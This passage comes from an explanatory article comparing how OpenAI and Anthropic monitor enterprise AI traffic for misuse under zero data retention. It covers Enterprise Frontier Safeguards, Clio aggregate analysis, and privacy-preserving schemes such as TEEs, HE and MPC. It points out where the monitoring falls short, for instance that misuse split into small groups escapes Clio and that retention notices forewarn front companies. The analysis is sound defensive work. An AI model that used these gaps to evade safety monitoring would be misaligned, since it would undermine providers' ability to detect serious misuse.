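| Safety Retention | Content that classifiers flag as a possible violation | Yes |

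OpenAI can impose Private Retention or Safety Retention on a customer that has ZDR. Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", is the encrypted-log exception described earlier. Safety Retention allows human review, but only where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before either change. This is fair to an honest business, which can then stop sending sensitive material, but it also warns a front company before OpenAI has kept any readable records. Safety Retention therefore seems better suited to deterring a suspicious customer, or to investigating its users, than to catching the customer itself.

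OpenAI keeps suspected child sexual abuse images for human review under every privacy setting. US law requires the company to report apparent abuse material. An automatically assigned category and severity wouldn't be enough for a report, because someone has to confirm what the image shows.

Some products also keep data for reasons unrelated to monitoring. For instance, a customer can't use ZDR with stored files or fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own data), because these features require OpenAI to store data.

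Under ZDR, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers so that it can enforce its rules. A provider with those results can count how often an account's requests raise suspicion, even after deleting every prompt. It could probably spot many best-of-N attacks this way, as long as the classifier flags enough of the variations. But it couldn't connect two questions that each looked harmless, and it would have a readable list of which accounts had raised suspicion.

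### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule because it considered classifier results insufficient for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models. Its *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to version 5.2 of each, which it designated in November. The rule also applies to customers who use the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The argument for the rule is strongest when the customer is a victim. Anthropic reports that some recent misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers, and says such theft is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Over a week, a thief's requests will probably differ from the employee's, even though a single request may look normal.

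Anthropic also says that, by default, none of its own staff can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a flag or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer.

Many customers found this unacceptable, mainly because of legal and contractual obligations rather than distrust of Anthropic. A company that lets another business hold its data may have to notify its own customers and revise its contracts. The law also restricts who can see some material, such as privileged legal documents, drug-safety reports and non-public financial information, so even an honest Anthropic reviewer should not read it.

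Others were protecting data that loses its value once it leaks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private puzzles, declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. Once a developer has the puzzles, outsiders may doubt that later scores reflect real ability, even if the developer never trains on the puzzles.

Anthropic relaxed the rule in response to these objections. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications until Anthropic's replacement system is ready. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists retention as required unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception.

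This transitional offer weakens the claim that retention is essential for every customer. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the retention rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", but a few weeks later it was prepared to do without retention for some customers. The exception is more understandable because it covers only internal applications, and a bank using a model for its own staff is a much smaller risk than an app open to anyone. Anthropic also keeps its real-time classifiers running and can withdraw the exception after misuse. But a bank employee's login can still be stolen, and the risk of stolen logins was one of the main reasons for keeping the data.

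### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic calls the replacement Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The customer stores the records and receives the flags. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons.

More than 100 customers helped shape Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic spent months working with eight members of a security group for major financial institutions on who should hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a person could look. Anthropic's announcement covers most of these questions but doesn't explain in detail what the automated review can see.

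It is also unclear where the review runs. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote on X that it is "done via automated systems we provide to you", which could mean software inside the customer's account. A bank quoted in the announcement says it will keep custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but warns that cloud companies will bill customers for storage, reads, writes and "data egress", which occurs when data leave a cloud company's systems or move between regions. At least some versions therefore probably send records elsewhere to be read.

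A customer could block network access for software running in its own account, except for a small channel that carries flags. But software running at Anthropic could copy whatever it receives, and the customer would have to rely on Anthropic's promise that it won't.

EFS has three separate options: customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. A company that chooses only customer-owned storage may not have ruled out review by Anthropic's staff, so knowing that a company uses EFS isn't enough to tell who can read its conversations.

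The programme was still at an early stage in late November 2026. Anthropic's page on Covered Models described a phased rollout beginning in the autumn, with temporary ZDR in the meantime. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, the form for requesting access, says that completing it doesn't guarantee a place.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies looked like opposites at the start of the summer but ended up similar. Both companies now accept that detecting some attacks requires a record of earlier requests, and both want customers to be able to keep that record themselves. They still differ mainly in what the provider receives and how much of the system is available to customers.

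### Investigating an alarm and appealing against it

Customer-held logs work well for the security tester. The bank receives an alert, opens the tester's requests and finds the contract that authorised them. It can settle the matter without revealing its weaknesses to outsiders. It is also better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to find out whether someone has stolen an employee's login.

The arrangement also gives the customer more work. Sanchit Vir Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, told CBINEWS that ZDR shifts the work of investigating but doesn't remove it. He also said that Private Safety Processing isn't a forensic record and that OpenAI hasn't presented it as one. A customer that wants to reconstruct an attack needs to keep its own complete log, with names and times, rather than rely on the records OpenAI's system selects.

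If a small app developer ignores the alerts because it has no staff to investigate them, OpenAI can still restrict the account. Anthropic's announcement doesn't say what happens when a customer ignores a flag.

OpenAI lets customers appeal by sharing relevant information, but a law firm may have no right to disclose the conversation that would clear it. The firm could explain the context in general terms, but OpenAI would have to trust the explanation. A front company could offer an equally plausible explanation, or share only the conversations that support its story.

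The firm could use the signed hash chain from the previous section to prove that one disputed exchange was genuine, so both sides would be arguing about the same text. This wouldn't prove that the exchange was harmless, and the reviewer might need the surrounding conversation to decide.

The user has the weakest position, because keeping the provider's reviewers out doesn't give the user privacy from their employer. When a bank's employee triggers an alert, the bank receives it and decides what to do. The employee may not know about the alert, and an employer that monitors its staff for other reasons could use the conversation against them. OpenAI's preview describes appeals by customers, not by their users.

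Appeals against a TEE's decision would be even harder if nobody kept a readable copy of the log. Tetali lists appeals and incidents among the challenges for these architectures. When an ordinary monitor malfunctions, an engineer can examine the inputs that caused it. The engineer can't do this with an attested program that blocks all access unless someone approves a special version for debugging, and that version could become the easiest way to read the log.

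These protections, and the difficulties that come with them, mostly don't apply to people who use ChatGPT at home. According to Axios, OpenAI designed Private Safety Processing for eligible businesses, and ZDR doesn't cover the Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic's consumer plans already retained conversations before the June rule. Home users therefore remain under ordinary monitoring, where staff may read a flagged chat but can also see if it was harmless.

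### Looking for trends instead of people

If a provider only wants to know what kinds of misuse are becoming common, it doesn't need an alarm for each account. Anthropic introduced a system called Clio for this kind of analysis in 2024. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Another model turns the summaries into embeddings, and an algorithm groups similar ones.
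3. A language model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The system discards groups that cover too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

Staff see the descriptions and sizes of the groups, not the conversations. Models read the plaintext at the start, so Clio is not encryption, but it greatly reduces how much people need to read.

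Clio found misuse that a check on individual requests had missed. Some accounts were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. No single conversation was obviously abusive, but together they formed a recognisable group. Clio can also improve other detectors. If a group consists largely of nurses whose questions about overdoses keep getting flagged, staff can discover the detector's mistake without opening each nurse's log.

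Clio's minimum group size protects individuals but also hides rare misuse. Suppose Clio shows only groups of at least 50 accounts, and 100 people among a million users are planning frauds. If all 100 use the same script, they may appear as a group. If they are split evenly among ten different frauds, every group is too small to appear. A user working alone on something nobody else has tried, who may be the most dangerous, would not appear either.

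Even when a group appears, its description doesn't identify which accounts to suspend. Anthropic has also run Clio with results linked to individual accounts for safety investigations. This makes the results much more useful for enforcement, but it gives up the protection of showing staff only groups.

Anthropic has since used Clio to study, in aggregate, which work tasks people give to its models, and Google researchers have built Urania, which adds differential privacy to a similar analysis. The random noise involved barely changes a count over many people. If 1,095 accounts match a description, noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 still leaves a good estimate of the total. The same noise would make an alarm about a single account unreliable, because of the limits on recall described in the discussion of differential privacy.

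### How the schemes compare

For HE and MPC, the costs below come from the prototypes and calculations in earlier sections. "Text" means that the method processes the conversations themselves, and "scores" means that it processes the output of a classifier that has already run on them in plaintext.

| Scheme | Who must be trusted? | Cost | Who can investigate an alarm? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
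| Ordinary 30-day log | The provider and its reviewers | Low | The provider | The customer or user, and the provider can check the text |
| Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, to run its software as described | Customer-controlled storage under ZDR | The customer | The customer, by sharing information with OpenAI |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic, to run its software as described | No charge from Anthropic, but cloud fees for customer-owned storage | The customer | The announcement sets out no procedure |
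| TEE that reads the log | The chip makers, the program's auditor and anyone with physical access | Typically less than 7% extra computation on an H100 | Whoever keeps a readable copy | The customer, if it can reveal the records |
| Clio | The provider, whose models read everything | At least one model call per conversation | Nobody, unless results link to accounts | Nobody needs to, unless results link to accounts |
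| HE on text, with a split key | The provider, not to misuse the plaintext its model handles or submit the wrong result for decryption | About 1.25 cents per short exchange for a small classifier | The customer, if it keeps a readable copy | The customer, by revealing records |
| HE on scores, with a split key | The provider, to score honestly and delete the text | About 100 gigabytes of storage per million scores | The customer, if it keeps a readable copy | The customer, by revealing records |
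| MPC between customer and provider | The customer, to build the circuit correctly and supply the whole log | From under a second to about 20 seconds per round for the smaller rules tested | The customer | The customer, by revealing records |
| MPC between independent servers | The operators, not to combine their shares | About a second per short text on two GPUs, plus preparation | Whoever keeps a readable copy | The customer, if it can reveal the records |
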